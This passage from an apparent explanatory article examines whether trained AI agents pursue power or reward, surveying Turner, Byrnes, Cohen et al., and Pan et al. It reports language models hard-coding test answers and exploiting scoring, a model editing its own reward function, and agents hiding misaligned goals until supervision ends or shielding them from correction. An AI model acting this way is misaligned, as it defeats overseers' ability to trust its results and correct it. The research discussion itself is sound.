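*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, finding some truth in the thesis but questioning how much it predicts. In many situations, no suitable definition of power ranks the agent's options, so the thesis does not predict which one the agent will choose. The thesis is more informative about agents that have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

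Ngo still took the danger seriously despite his criticism of optimal policies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he wrote with colleagues, argues that highly capable policies will probably learn broad goals that differ from what people want, and that many such goals encourage power-seeking. Such a policy would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would earn high reward in training, which would reinforce the goals behind its behaviour, and it might seek power more openly once training ended. An agent could therefore be dangerous after training even if it was near-optimal during training. This argument depends on claims about which goals networks learn, which cannot be derived from theorems about optimal policies.

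### Reward as an update signal

Turner also came to reject the idea that trained agents aim at reward. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is about policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent has no separate model of its environment to plan with. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward.

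In REINFORCE, the return sets the size of each update, so a return of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a return of 1. The reward affects the agent by changing its network, which need not receive the reward as an input. Suppose an engineer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever parts of the network led the robot to do this, such as those for recognising and grasping rubbish. Turner sees no reason why training should make the robot care about the button if predictions about the button played no part in its decision.

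Turner argues that when training selects for high reward, it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, so it need not favour agents that want reward. For example, if the agent earns a reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the level, an agent that goes to red objects scores as well as one that wants reward. He also points to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things.

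Critics point out that most practical algorithms multiply the update by an advantage rather than by the raw reward, which pushes the policy more consistently towards higher returns. This is a good reason to expect smaller optimality gaps. But knowing how training changes the policy doesn't establish what the policy aims at.

### Agents that choose what to experience

A tabular learner that tried every action in every situation, including pressing its own reward button, would eventually learn to press the button. Turner replies that real agents don't explore this way. A person could find cocaine extremely rewarding, but they don't become an addict just because it exists. An embodied agent that tried everything at least once would quickly destroy itself.

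An agent might also avoid certain experiences deliberately. Suppose the robot cares about putting rubbish away and understands how its training works. It could foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button more often and put away less rubbish, which would give it a reason not to press the button.

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI algorithms modelled on the brain, has developed this point for agents that plan with a model of the world and learn continuously. In such an agent's early experience, completing the task and receiving reward go together, so it could come to want either one or both. If it mainly wants to complete the task and is by then smart enough to understand its situation, it may deliberately avoid situations where one happens without the other, leaving its exploration incomplete. Byrnes does not find this especially reassuring, because an agent could use the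 same strategy to protect goals that its designers had got slightly wrong.

Some researchers doubt that task and reward would match closely enough for this to work. If people rate an agent's answers, the agent can almost always score slightly better by choosing the answer they will rate highest than by choosing the best answer. These cases come up in nearly every episode, so the agent can't avoid them, and each one slightly favors the goal of getting high ratings over the goal of giving good answers. Byrnes replies that a small advantage need not determine which goal the agent learns, because other features of training, such as penalties on complexity, may have the opposite effect. The free energy formula from the work on stagewise learning describes this trade-off between return and complexity, but nobody has measured its terms for goals like these.

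The argument about deliberate avoidance also applies only to agents with considerable foresight. PPO agents playing Atari games have no goals to protect, and they fail to explore because their random actions don't take them far enough.

### The case for expecting reward-seeking

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne set out the opposing case in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test which is right by putting a card with a high number in front of the camera. If it receives the card's number as its reward, an agent that plans to maximise reward will leave the card there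 and try to prevent anyone from removing it.

The argument is about what a capable planner would do if it aimed at the reward it expected to receive. Its weakest point is the assumption that training would produce such a planner. Turner denies that policy gradient methods would do so, and he could hold this view about trained agents even if he agreed with the argument's conclusion about the card.

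The stronger claim, that trained agents maximise reward by default, also has prominent supporters. In comments on his essay, Turner describes a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argued that trained policies would maximise reward even outside the situations they trained on. Turner writes that Bengio later seemed to qualify this. Another commenter suggested that Bengio may have meant only that training searches for a reward-maximising policy, but Turner replied that he was fairly sure Bengio meant the trained policies themselves.

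Reward-seeking is more plausible in language models than in Turner's robot example. He had argued that a new agent has no concept of reward, so training will strengthen other motives first. But pretraining data includes text about reinforcement learning, so a language model may already produce thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and training can then strengthen them. Turner has withdrawn this part of his argument and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He also worries that a model could learn from its training text that smart AIs always seek reward, and then behave that way.

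Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, accepts its basic point that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. He still thinks that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and is unsure how strategic they will become.

### Planning and search

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that Turner's argument leaves out methods that plan. With enough search, AlphaZero would reach the end of every line of play and use the true results, so errors in its network's estimates would no longer matter. Gwern therefore describes the network as a cache, a store of approximate answers that reduces the amount of search needed. As evidence that such systems pursue their actual reward, he notes that they give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if this makes winning more certain. Their reward depends only on who wins, so they maximise the chance of winning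 rather than the margin of victory.

Turner replies that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the trained network, whose estimates might reflect things that correlated with winning in training, such as capturing pieces. He agrees that reward would be the system's main target if most of its strength came from searching directly over the reward.

Tests on solved games suggest both are partly right. Search corrected nearly all of the strong Leela network's mistakes in chess endgames, but very large searches made KataGo worse at the hardest Go endgames. Gwern's argument is correct for unlimited search, but real programs can search far less than that.

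Even a perfect search would maximize reward only as the agent's model defines it. AlphaZero searches over legal moves, and its model doesn't include the computer it runs on, the stored score or its engineers, so it can't consider changing the record of who won. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument requires an agent whose world model includes the process that delivers its reward.

### More capable agents and flawed rewards

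If trained agents come closer to the optimum as they become more capable, they should also become better at exploiting mistakes in the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by giving agents slightly wrong rewards in four environments, including a traffic simulation and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, for example through network size and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the reward the designers wanted. In some cases, behaviour shifted sharply once capability passed a threshold.

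In the traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys, but one flawed reward was the average speed of the cars. Suppose ten cars are on a motorway and two are waiting to join. If the two join, everyone slows to 15 metres per second. If they stay stationary on the slip road, the ten travel at 20 and the average over all twelve cars is 16.7. The reward is therefore higher when the two cars are kept waiting, although they never arrive. A large network in the experiment learned to keep cars waiting by blocking the slip road.

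Someone who had watched only the smaller agents would not have expected this change in behaviour, but could have foreseen it by calculating the optimal policy for the average-speed reward. This supports Turner's original reason for studying the optimal policy. However, the optimal policy would have been a poor guide to the smaller agents, and calculating it could not have shown at what size the behaviour would change.

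### Reward hacking in language models

Researchers usually call such behaviour reward hacking, and they have found many examples of it in recent language models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, became known for making programs pass their tests by writing the expected answers into the code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of its attempts at a broader set of tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

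Such exploits make a model's results harder to interpret. If a model passes 60 out of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating, its automatic score is 60%, but it completed only 45% of the tasks as the designers intended. Which figure is relevant depends on whether the question is how well the model obtains the reward or how well it does the work.

An exploit shows that the learner found an unintended way to earn high reward, but its policy may still be far from optimal. For example, a model that cheats on 15 tasks and fails 40 others is well below the optimum if those 40 could also be solved or exploited. The exploit's score is only a lower bound on the optimal score. If it is higher than any intended solution could earn, the policy the designers wanted was not optimal for the reward they wrote.

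Whether the model aims at reward is a separate matter. In December 2025, Turner argued that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the stated task. The other is reward optimisation, in which it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests and has three options:

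| Option | Program works | Tests pass | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write correct code | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Write the expected answers into the code | No | Yes | 1 |
| Overwrite the stored reward | No | No | 1 |

A model whose goal is a working program would choose only the first option, one whose goal is to pass the tests could choose either of the first two, and one whose goal is reward could choose any of them. A model that hard-codes the expected answers therefore probably doesn't have a working program as its main goal. But this behaviour doesn't show whether the model's goal is to pass the tests or to get reward, or whether it has only learned a habit of taking shortcuts.

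Reading the model's reasoning may not settle the matter either. Turner lists four explanations for why a model might write that it should do something "to get higher reward". It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AIs, pursuing reward as a means to some other goal, or valuing reward for itself.

Overwriting the stored reward would be more revealing, but so far it has been rare. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as evidence for his view, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that wanted reward might have failed to notice the opportunity. The few cases that did occur also suggest that a model trained on milder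 forms of gaming can sometimes go on to tamper with its reward.

Turner has said that his prediction would be proved wrong if a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and not instructed to maximise reward, met two conditions. Across varied tasks, it would have to choose higher reward without completing the task over completing it for less reward in more than 70% of cases. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. Meeting both conditions would be strong evidence of reward-seeking. Failing to meet them would be weaker evidence against it, because a reward-seeking model could leave the signal alone if it predicted that interference would be detected.
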